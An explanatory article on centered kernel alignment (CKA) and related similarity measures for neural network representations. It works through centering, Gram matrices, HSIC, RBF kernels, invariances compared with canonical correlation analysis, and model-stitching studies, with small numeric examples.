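# Centered Kernel Alignment and Related Methods for Comparing Neural Network Representations

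## Why comparing two networks' representations is hard

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, arrange the same set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) brought it into deep learning, and it is now commonly used to compare networks' internal representations. Comparing two networks directly is hard because each turns an input into a list of numbers, and the numbers at the same position in the two lists do not correspond to each other.

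### What a layer produces

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, each of which is a set of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for a photo of a cat.

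Researchers usually run a fixed set of inputs through the network and stack the results in an activation matrix. Each row is the layer's encoding of one input, and each column contains one neuron's responses to the whole set. A thousand photos and 512 neurons give a matrix with 1,000 rows and 512 columns. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as this matrix in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

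Outputs are easier to compare than representations. In an image classifier, the third output can stand for the same class in every network, so two networks' outputs can be compared directly. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks with similar outputs may have quite different internal representations.

### Two identical networks that look different

Suppose network A has one hidden layer of two neurons and receives images of a cat, a dog and a truck. Network B is network A with the two neurons swapped.

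| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| truck | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The two activation matrices differ in every entry. Suppose the final score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2 in A, and neuron 2 minus neuron 1 in B. Both networks then give 4 for the cat, 2 for the dog and −3 for the truck, and their scores match on every other input too.

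Neurons in a layer of any size can be swapped in the same way without changing the network's function, provided their weights move with them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes reordering the rows of the weight matrix leading into a layer, reordering the layer's constants the same way, and then reordering the columns of the next weight matrix to match. A layer of M neurons has M! such orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favor any ordering, so a neuron's position in the layer has no meaning.

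One could try to undo the shuffle by finding each neuron's partner. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Convergent Learning* with four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. The study paired neurons by correlating every neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another. Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, but others had no close match. In the first layer, the best correlations ranged from close to 1 down to about 0.3, and on average the pairing was worst in the fourth layer. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six filters to cover human faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a partner. When two layers have different numbers of neurons, a complete one-to-one pairing is impossible,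 and their activation matrices have different shapes.

Neuron matching also assumes that individual neurons are the right units to match, and there is a good deal of evidence against that. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to humans. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise concludes that neurons are not the natural units for breaking a network down. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reduced a 512-neuron layer of an image network to 25 directions, each a weighted mix of neurons, and accuracy barely fell. Accuracy did suffer when they restricted the 20 leading directions to the 100 most relevant neurons. From this they infer that each direction draws on five or more neurons on average. Li and colleagues found some information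 in single neurons and some in small groups.

### Dot products, centering and principal components

A few pieces of arithmetic recur in everything that follows, and the toy network is enough to show them.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In network A, the cat and the dog have a dot product of 5×4 + 1×2 = 22, while the cat and the truck have only 5×0 + 1×3 = 3. The dot product also scales with the vectors' lengths, so doubling every activation for the cat would double both figures. The cosine removes this effect by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It is 0.96 for the cat and the dog, and 0.20 for the cat and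 the truck.

The cosine is a sensible measure of similarity within one network but not between networks. The truck is (0, 3) in A and (3, 0) in B, so the cosine between them is 0, the value for two unrelated vectors, although A and B compute the same thing. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio encountered this problem in real networks in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018). They trained one group of five networks on correctly labeled images and another group on the same images with scrambled labels, which a network can only memorize. Using a more flexible measure, they found that later layers were more similar among networks in the first group than among those in the second. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal this difference.

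Centering subtracts each column's mean from the entries in that column of the activation matrix. The column means in A are 3 and 2, so the rows become (2, −1) for the cat, (1, 0) for the dog and (−3, 1) for the truck. Without centering, adding 100 to neuron 1 for every input would raise the cosine between cat and truck from 0.20 to above 0.999 and make all three inputs look nearly identical, even though the next layer can cancel the addition with its constant. Centering removes the added 100, so the differences between the inputs are visible again.

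Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For neuron 1 it is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, and for neuron 2 it is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.7. The three inputs therefore differ mainly along neuron 1. They differ even more along a slanted axis, roughly 0.94 times neuron 1 minus 0.34 times neuron 2, which accounts for about 99 percent of the total variance. This axis is the first principal component. Each later component is the axis of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Network B has the same first component with the two multipliers swapped.

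Real networks seem to share their large principal components too. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 test images on the first two principal components of the same layer in two networks with the same architecture but different random initializations. The images formed similar arrangements in both plots.

### Comparing relations between inputs

A Gram matrix is a table with the similarity of every pair of inputs according to one representation. With dot products as the similarity, network A has this one:

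| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 26 | 22 | 3 |
| dog | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| truck | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Network B has the same Gram matrix, since swapping the neurons only changes the order in which the products are added. Networks with different numbers of neurons can also have the same Gram matrix. Suppose network C replaces neuron 1 with two neurons that carry 0.6 and 0.8 times its signal. The cat becomes (3, 4, 1), the dog (2.4, 3.2, 2) and the truck (0, 0, 3). Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, every dot product stays the same, and so does the Gram matrix.

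CKA measures how similar the inputs are to each other within each network, then compares the two resulting tables of similarities, called Gram matrices. These matrices are comparable because their rows and columns stand for inputs, which, unlike neurons, are common to both networks. The only requirement is that both networks receive the same inputs in the same order. The CKA score is the normalized match between the two Gram matrices after centering.

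One can center the Gram matrix directly by subtracting from each entry its row mean and column mean, then adding the mean of the whole matrix. For the entry for the cat and the dog, this gives 22 − 17 − 16 + 13 = 2, which is also the dot product of their centered rows, (2, −1) and (1, 0).

Comparing Gram matrices does not remove the effect of every harmless change to a network. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the output. Doing this to neuron 2 in network A raises the dot product of dog and truck from 6 to 600. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that the range of similarity scores compatible with the same function widens as the network gets wider, up to a limit. It also proves that if the chosen inputs satisfy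 a rank condition (roughly, none is redundant), such changes can bring a wide enough network's similarity to a reference network arbitrarily close to 1, even when the two compute entirely different functions. These results describe what deliberate changes can achieve, which may be far from what ordinary training produces. Still, a score based on Gram matrices measures the geometry of a representation, which is not determined by the function the network computes.

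### How the idea reached deep learning

Comparing networks by the distances between their activations predates deep learning. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, used this method to answer an objection from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that nobody could say when two networks represent something in the same way, because nobody could say when the dimensions of their activation spaces were the same. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions need not match in meaning or number, because one can compute the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlate the two lists of distances. They tested this on small networks that sorted light readings into five colors. Networks with the same input format but different random starts had correlations above 0.87. Among three of the four input formats,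 correlations stayed above 0.8 even between networks with different formats.

Neuroscientists faced a harder version of the problem because a brain scan and a computer model have no units in common. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed describing each by a table of dissimilarities between stimuli and comparing the tables. *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*, an explanatory page from the Cambridge brain-research unit MRC CBU, defines the dissimilarity between two stimuli as 1 minus the correlation between their response patterns, so identical patterns get 0 and exactly opposite ones get 2. These tables can also be used to compare two people, two brain regions, or a human and a monkey.

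The "kernel alignment" in CKA came from a separate line of work in machine learning. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. Some learning algorithms use their data only through these scores, so the choice of kernel is critical. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* that a kernel could be judged before training by comparing its Gram matrix with an ideal one built from the correct labels. They treated each matrix as one long vector and took the cosine between the two.

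Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added the centering and illustrated the need for it with data at just two points, one labeled −1 and the other +1, and a kernel equal to the dot product plus 1. The kernel separates the labels perfectly. Yet the uncentered alignment is only about 0.71 when half the data sit at each point, and it changes with the proportions, whereas the centered alignment is 1 for any mixture. On a real dataset of DNA sequences, one of five they used, the centered alignment of a kernel correlated at 0.95 with the kernel's accuracy. The uncentered alignment correlated at −0.45, so a user who chose kernels by it would have tended to pick the worse ones.

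Researchers who compared networks directly mostly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the most correlated linear combinations of two sets of features. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues applied it after discarding the directions with little variance. A year later, Morcos and colleagues refined the method by giving more weight to the combinations that account for more of a layer's activity. Kornblith and colleagues then compared similarity tables, as neuroscientists had done, using CKA, the centered, normalized score from the kernel literature. They tested it on two copies of a ten-layer image network trained from different random starts, where each layer in one copy should be most similar to the same layer in the other. CKA with dot products picked the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 and 10.6 percent for two versions of plain CCA. The difference was much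 smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where every measure they tried did reasonably well.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) lists CKA, representational similarity analysis, and linear prediction of one system's responses from another's as the common measures, and notes that they often give conflicting results for the same systems.

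### What researchers ask of such scores

The layer-matching test is a simple case of finding which layers correspond in two networks. This question is more interesting when the networks differ in depth or design and the answer isn't known in advance. Comparing representations can also help determine whether two training runs learn the same thing. Similar accuracy isn't enough to show this. The four networks in Li and colleagues' study had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but some of their units had no counterpart.

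The third question, what further training changes, has become common now that developers train language models in several stages. The comparison is between an earlier and a later version of the same model. *PRISM* (2026) used CKA to separate the effects of two stages and found that training on selected data reshaped the models' representational geometry, while later reinforcement learning left it largely intact. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA fell to between 0.7 and 0.9.

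## How CKA is computed

CKA compares two centered Gram matrices. When their entries are dot products, the score is called linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues use by default.

### From activations to a score

The computation starts with n inputs and two networks, or two layers of one network. One layer's activations go into a matrix X with n rows and p₁ columns, and the other's into a matrix Y with n rows and p₂ columns. Row i stands for the same input in both. An input doesn't have to be a whole image or document. For translation models, Kornblith and colleagues ran 3,000 sentences through the networks and gave each of the 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) its own row.

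The next step is to choose a kernel k and compute a Gram matrix for each layer. In the first layer's matrix K, the entry Kᵢⱼ is k(xᵢ, xⱼ), where xᵢ is row i of X. The second layer's matrix L is defined the same way, using the rows of Y. If k is the dot product, then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Both matrices are n by n, however many neurons the layers have.

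Both Gram matrices then need centering. In matrix notation, the centered version of K is HKH, with

H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is an n-by-n matrix of ones. Multiplying by H on the left subtracts the mean of each column, and multiplying on the right subtracts the mean of each row. If the Gram matrix is built from dot products, centering the columns of X first gives the same result, as Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTAlign*, a study of how to link image models to text models.

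Multiplying the matching entries of the two centered matrices and adding up the products gives their inner product. Dividing that by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and for a product of two symmetric matrices it equals the sum of the products of their matching entries. The formula centers only L because centering one of the two matrices is enough, as Cortes and colleagues prove: centering the other as well leaves the inner product unchanged. (This is the standard estimate of HSIC from a sample; an unbiased one also exists.)

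HSIC depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in X multiplies every dot product in K by four, and HSIC with it. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by the HSIC of each matrix with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels, so code for CKA can leave it out. The normalization matters a great deal. In the layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for linear HSIC without the normalization.

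### An example with four inputs

Suppose one layer has two neurons, the other has one, and four inputs produce these activations:

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Every column already has a mean of zero, so centering changes nothing. The Gram matrix of X is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
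| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The Gram matrix of Y has the same four entries in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. Only that corner contributes to the inner product, which is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The denominator is the product of the two Gram matrices' Frobenius norms. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √8, or about 2.83, for the Gram matrix of X and √4 = 2 for that of Y. Linear CKA is therefore 4 / (2.83 × 2), or about 0.71.

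Both layers place inputs 1 and 2 on opposite sides of zero. They differ in how they represent inputs 3 and 4, which are as far apart as inputs 1 and 2 in X but identical in Y.

### The features form

There is a second route to the same number, and it never builds a Gram matrix. With centered columns, each entry of K is a sum over the neurons of X, Kᵢⱼ = Σᵣ XᵢᵣXⱼᵣ, and each entry of L is a sum over the neurons of Y, Lᵢⱼ = Σₛ YᵢₛYⱼₛ. Multiplying matching entries, adding over all pairs of inputs and regrouping the terms gives

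Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = Σᵣₛ (Σᵢ XᵢᵣYᵢₛ)(Σⱼ XⱼᵣYⱼₛ) = Σᵣₛ (Σᵢ XᵢᵣYᵢₛ)²

The two brackets are the same number, since i and j both just run over the inputs. That number is the dot product of column r of X with column s of Y, which is one of the entries of YᵀX. The whole sum is therefore the squared Frobenius norm of YᵀX:

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖YᵀX‖²

The explainer *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail* derives the same result using traces instead. It writes ‖YᵀX‖² as tr(XᵀYYᵀX) and moves the last factor to the front, which doesn't change the trace. This gives tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the inner product of the two Gram matrices.

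Applying the identity to the numerator and to both parts of the denominator gives

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Linear CKA has an "inputs" form, which compares n-by-n tables of similarities between inputs, and a "features" form, which compares columns of activations. For centered data, each entry of YᵀX is n − 1 times the covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other, which measures how much their activations rise and fall together. The numerator is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances over all such pairs. Because CKA uses every pair, it avoids the neuron-matching problem that Li and colleagues encountered.

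In the example, YᵀX is (2, 0), and its squared norm is 4. XᵀX has 2 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is again √8, and YᵀY is 2. The score is 0.71, as before.

The features form also makes it easy to see the effect of rescaling a column. Multiplying X's second column by 3 leaves YᵀX at (2, 0), because Y has no covariance with that column. But the second diagonal entry of XᵀX rises from 2 to 18, which raises the matrix's norm to √(4 + 324), or about 18.1. CKA falls to 4 / (18.1 × 2) = 0.11. X still contains the same information, including an exact copy of Y in its first column, but most of its variance now lies in the difference between inputs 3 and 4, which is absent from Y.

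Rotating X, unlike stretching it, does not change the score. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the first row into (0.71, 0.71) and the third into (−0.71, 0.71). YᵀX becomes (1.41, 1.41), whose squared entries still add up to 4, and every dot product between inputs stays the same.

The features form uses less memory than the Gram matrix form when there are more inputs than neurons, and more when there are fewer. For the 75,804 tokens in the translation experiment, each Gram matrix would have about 5.7 billion entries, or 23 gigabytes at four bytes each. If the two layers had 1,000 neurons each, the features form would need only tables of a million entries. Roschmann and colleagues give its memory use as on the order of nd + d², where n is the number of inputs and d is the width of the wider layer. This grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than to its square, which they consider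 a practical advantage when training with large batches.

For convolutional image networks, the Gram matrix can be smaller than the table used by the features form. These networks apply each filter at many positions in the image, so a layer with 96 filters and a 32-by-32 grid of positions produces 98,304 activations per image. The features form would need a table of 9.7 billion entries for that layer, while the Gram matrix for 1,000 images has one million.

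Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) includes both forms. It uses each form to compare 100 random inputs, with ten features each, to a copy of those features with random noise added. Both forms return 0.55761.

### CKA as a cosine

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, each treated as a vector of its n² entries. The dot product of these vectors is the inner product of the matrices, and their lengths are the Frobenius norms, so the formula for CKA matches the formula for a cosine. In the four-input example, each vector has 16 entries and the angle is 45 degrees.

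Unlike an ordinary cosine, CKA is never negative. For linear CKA, this is because the numerator in the features form is a sum of squares. Cortes and colleagues prove the same for any pair of valid kernels (those equivalent to a dot product between some set of features). The score is 1 when one centered Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Linear CKA is 0 when every neuron in one layer has zero covariance with every neuron in the other.

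CKA values between 0 and 1 are easy to misread. If each layer has a single neuron, linear CKA equals the square of the correlation between the two neurons, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA of only 0.25.

Linear CKA has the same formula as the RV coefficient, which statisticians had already been using for decades. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review*, trace RV to work by Yves Escoufier in the early 1970s. Both coefficients treat two sets of measurements as related if they put the same observations in similar relative positions. A typical use of RV is to check whether descriptions of the same wines by taste and by chemistry agree. Ramsay, ten Berge and Styan (1984), in *Matrix Correlation*, listed RV among the matrix correlations that do not change when either matrix is rotated.

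Josse and Holmes complain that different disciplines kept rediscovering such coefficients, and that the machine-learning literature on HSIC seems to have overlooked RV. They also warn that preprocessing can change the score considerably, which applies to CKA too. Rescaling every column to unit variance first makes the numerator a sum of squared correlations instead of squared covariances. In the four-input example, this rescaling would undo the threefold stretch and raise CKA from 0.11 back to 0.71.

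Kornblith and colleagues also equate linear CKA with Tucker's congruence coefficient, a cosine that psychologists used to compare the results of factor analyses. However, Abdi explains in *Congruence* (2022) that the congruence coefficient normally compares two tables of scores entry by entry and can range from −1 to 1. It equals RV only for positive semidefinite matrices, such as Gram matrices of dot products.

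In the cat, dog and truck example from the previous section, networks A and B compute the same function with their two neurons swapped. The congruence coefficient between their centered activations is −10/16, or about −0.63. But the coefficient between their centered Gram matrices is 1, so their linear CKA is also 1.

### The RBF kernel

Linear CKA measures similarity between inputs with dot products, but the general formula accepts other kernels. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the Gaussian kernel:

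k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The similarity between two activation vectors is 1 when they are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. At a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, at 2σ it is 0.14, and at 3σ it is 0.01. A small bandwidth therefore emphasizes close neighbors, because all larger distances give similarities near 0.

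A fixed bandwidth σ would make the score depend on the scale of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues avoid this by setting σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, separately for each representation. If every activation doubles, the median distance and σ double too, and the kernel values stay the same. According to a comment in Google's code, there are other ways to set the bandwidth, but the team didn't try them.

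In the four-input example, the median distance is 1.41 in X and 1 in Y. With the bandwidth equal to the median distance, RBF CKA is 0.71, the same as linear CKA to two decimal places. It rises to 0.76 at half the median and 0.80 at a fifth of the median. At a fifth, the Gram matrix of X is almost the identity matrix, because each input is similar only to itself. The Gram matrix of Y differs from the identity only because inputs 3 and 4 coincide. If no two inputs coincided in either layer, shrinking the bandwidth further would bring both matrices closer to the identity and CKA closer to 1, however differently the layers arranged the inputs. A high RBF CKA at a very small bandwidth is therefore weak evidence of similarity.

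The bandwidth also affected how well CKA matched layers in tests by Kornblith and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of layers correctly matched between networks trained from different random initializations. The Transformer figures are for activations taken after the network adds each sublayer's output to that sublayer's input.

| Kernel | Ten-layer image network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
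| Linear | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF, 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| RBF, 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF, 0.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 |

Kornblith and colleagues report that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they chose the linear one. The image network's results fit this except at the smallest bandwidth. In the Transformer column, however, the RBF kernel at bandwidth 0.4 beat the linear kernel by more than 24 percentage points, and at three other places inside the sublayers it led by between 1 and 14 points. It seems worth computing both, at least for Transformers.

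With a large enough bandwidth the choice stops mattering. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The proof uses the fact that exp(−u) is close to 1 − u when u is small. For a large σ, each kernel value is therefore about 1 minus a multiple of the squared distance. Centering removes the constant 1. The squared distance between two inputs is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Centering also removes the squared lengths, because each depends on only one of the two inputs, and this leaves a multiple of the centered dot products. (The same algebra makes linear CKA equivalent to a centered form of representational similarity analysis with squared distances, as Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between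 Representational Similarity Analysis*, points out.)

The result fails without centering. Alvarez gives an example with two inputs where the uncentered linear score is 3/√14, or about 0.80, while the uncentered Gaussian score is 1 at every bandwidth.

How large the bandwidth must be for RBF CKA to approximate linear CKA depends on the data. For each representation, Alvarez divides the largest distance between inputs by the median distance, and he calls the greater of the two ratios the eccentricity. The approximation holds when the bandwidth, measured in median distances, is far above the eccentricity. Outliers and separate clusters can raise the eccentricity and so widen the range of bandwidths where the two kernels may disagree. In representations with very many dimensions, distances tend to be nearly equal, so the eccentricity is close to 1. Alvarez recommends bandwidths below the eccentricity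 for detecting nonlinear structure with the RBF kernel. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) attributes the similarity at large bandwidths to the geometry of the feature space that the Gaussian kernel defines.

### What HSIC was built for

Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

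Covariance alone is a poor test of independence. Suppose x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and y is the square of x. Then x determines y completely, but their covariance, linear HSIC and linear CKA are all zero. Josse and Holmes note that an RV coefficient of zero likewise rules out only a linear relationship in general.

A kernel avoids this limitation because it is a dot product between richer features of the inputs, and HSIC sums the squared covariances between those features. The Gaussian (RBF) kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, which together can capture any nonlinear relationship. Kernels with this property are called universal, and for them the true HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. With the bandwidth set to the median distance, which is 1 for both variables, RBF CKA between x and y is 0.26.

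Kornblith and colleagues note that HSIC is not an estimator of mutual information, the standard measure of how many bits of information one variable provides about another. With a universal kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent, as mutual information is, but the two measure different things when the variables are dependent. *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues, 2005) introduced a separate quantity, the kernel mutual information. Near independence, it is an upper bound on one common estimate of mutual information.

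In the four-input example, each input has a different row in X, while inputs 3 and 4 share the same row in Y. If the four inputs are equally likely, the mutual information between X and Y is 1.5 bits. Tripling X's second column doesn't change the mutual information, because the rows of X are still all different, but it lowers linear CKA from 0.71 to 0.11.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that mutual information is not useful for comparing representations, because invertible transformations do not change it. If every layer of a network is invertible, no layer loses any information about the input, so the mutual information between any two layers is the same, however much the network rearranges the inputs between them.

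## What CKA ignores and how it differs from canonical correlation

Rotating a layer in the four-input example left linear CKA at 0.71, but tripling one neuron's activations lowered it to 0.11. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives 1 in both cases because neither rotation nor stretching changes its result. Which behavior is better depends on whether the scale of a direction in activation space matters in the network.

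### Three invariances

An invariance is a change to a representation that leaves a similarity score the same. For a score s(X, Y), three are important here:

| Invariance | Definition | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (orthogonal transformation) | s(XU, YV) = s(X, Y) whenever UᵀU = I and VᵀV = I | yes | yes |
| Uniform scaling | s(αX, βY) = s(X, Y) for any positive numbers α and β | yes | yes |
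| Invertible linear map | s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y) for any invertible matrices A and B | no | yes |

Rotation here includes reflections and any reordering of the neurons. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, as long as it doesn't shrink any direction to zero.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear transformation. A score has to ignore the order of the neurons, and one that ignores rotation does. Rotation also preserves every dot product and distance between the inputs' representations. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians, a network trained with a fixed rotation inserted between two layers has the same distribution of training trajectories as one without it. They simply expect a similarity score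 to ignore uniform scaling.

A score that ignores both rotations and the scale of each neuron must ignore every invertible linear map, because any invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation. CKA ignores rotations but not every invertible linear map, so it can't also ignore the harmless rescaling of ReLU neurons described earlier.

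### Too many neurons for the number of inputs

The first argument against the third invariance is a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues. If two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and their activation matrices have full rank, meaning that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, then a score with the third invariance can't distinguish their representations.

Let X and Y be two activation matrices with n rows, p columns and rank n, so p is at least n. The proof constructs an invertible matrix A that turns X into Y:

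1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in a p-dimensional space. Add p − n further rows that are independent of each other and at right angles to all the rows of X. The result is a square, invertible matrix X′.
2. Extend Y to a square, invertible matrix Y′ in the same way.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, because it is a product of invertible matrices.
4. Then X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
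5. For any third representation Z, the invariance gives s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Choosing Z = Y gives s(X, Y) = s(Y, Y), so any two such representations get the same score as a representation compared with itself.

The simplest case is a layer X that has one neuron per input, where each neuron has activation 1 for its own input and 0 for the others. X is then the identity matrix, and A is just Y. With this many neurons, a linear map can move every input anywhere, independently of the others. (Centering removes one dimension, so a centered matrix has rank n − 1 at most. The same conclusion then holds for any two centered matrices of rank n − 1.)

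Real layers can be this large. The image-network layer from the previous section produces 98,304 activations per image, so it has more neurons than CIFAR-10 has images (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing). Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a similarity score to need more examples than the network had for training.

CCA becomes unreliable well before the number of neurons reaches the number of inputs. If two representations are unrelated, their mean squared canonical correlation is on average about p₂/n, where p₂ is the number of neurons in the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. With 500 neurons and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.5.

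### Why scale could matter

The second argument is that training depends on the scale of directions. For a linear model trained with squared error, this follows from a formula in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020). By time t, the weight along a principal component with eigenvalue λ (proportional to its variance) has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance to its final value. With eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the weight for the larger component has covered 95 percent of the distance at t = 0.3, and the weight for the smaller one 26 percent. If training stops early, the model has mostly learned the larger component.

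Wadia and colleagues also study whitening, a linear map that removes these differences in scale by giving every principal component the same variance. They prove that if a network's first layer is fully connected and its starting weights have no preferred direction, gradient descent can use the training inputs only through their Gram matrix. With at least as many features as inputs, whitening turns the Gram matrix into the identity, which leaves no similarities between inputs to learn from. If the training and test inputs are whitened together, the network's predictions on test inputs are then no better than chance. The theorem of Kornblith and colleagues also assumes at least as many features as inputs. An invertible linear map, which CCA ignores, can therefore determine whether a network generalizes at all.

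The effect should be minimal when there are far more inputs than features. The proof also concerns the data given to a network. A hidden layer's activations change during training, so the proof applies to hidden layers only by analogy. Kornblith and colleagues cite similar results for infinitely wide networks. As further evidence that scale matters, they point to the popularity of batch normalization, which standardizes the scale of activations during training.

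"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also argues that the scale of directions in activation space carries useful information. Distances between inputs depend mainly on the large principal components, which tend to be similar across networks trained from different random initializations. Some methods for image generation and style transfer work by matching distances in a network's activation space, which suggests that these distances are not arbitrary.

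### Can the next layer undo the map?

The argument for the third invariance is based on how the next layer uses a layer's output, which is to multiply the activations X by a weight matrix W. If an invertible matrix A changes X to XA, changing the weights to A⁻¹W restores the original product, since XAA⁻¹W = XW, and the network's output stays the same. Morcos and colleagues consider CCA especially suitable for neural networks for this reason, since a layer's activations typically go through an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) before later layers use them.

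In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tested this by joining the first part of one trained image network to the last part of another with the same architecture but a different random initialization. They connected the parts with a single affine map and trained only that map. With a 20-layer residual network, the combined network usually came close to the original accuracy, and it kept 80 percent of that accuracy even at the worst joining point. So a linear map is often enough to make one network's activations usable by another.

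CKA can change when accuracy doesn't. The same study joined a network to itself through a linear map trained to lower CKA while keeping the network's performance. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. For comparison, successful joins between different residual networks had an average CKA of 0.92.

This is good evidence that a drop in CKA need not mean a loss of function. It is weaker evidence that the two networks represented the same things, because the trained map may do more than translate between them. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) used such joins to compare layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. This held for only 64 percent of layers in a residual network and 24 percent in a vision Transformer. They found that the trained maps tend to produce activations that are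 unlike any the receiving layers normally get but happen to lead to the right answers. Fitting the map to reproduce the receiving network's own activations, instead of training it on the task, avoided this failure.

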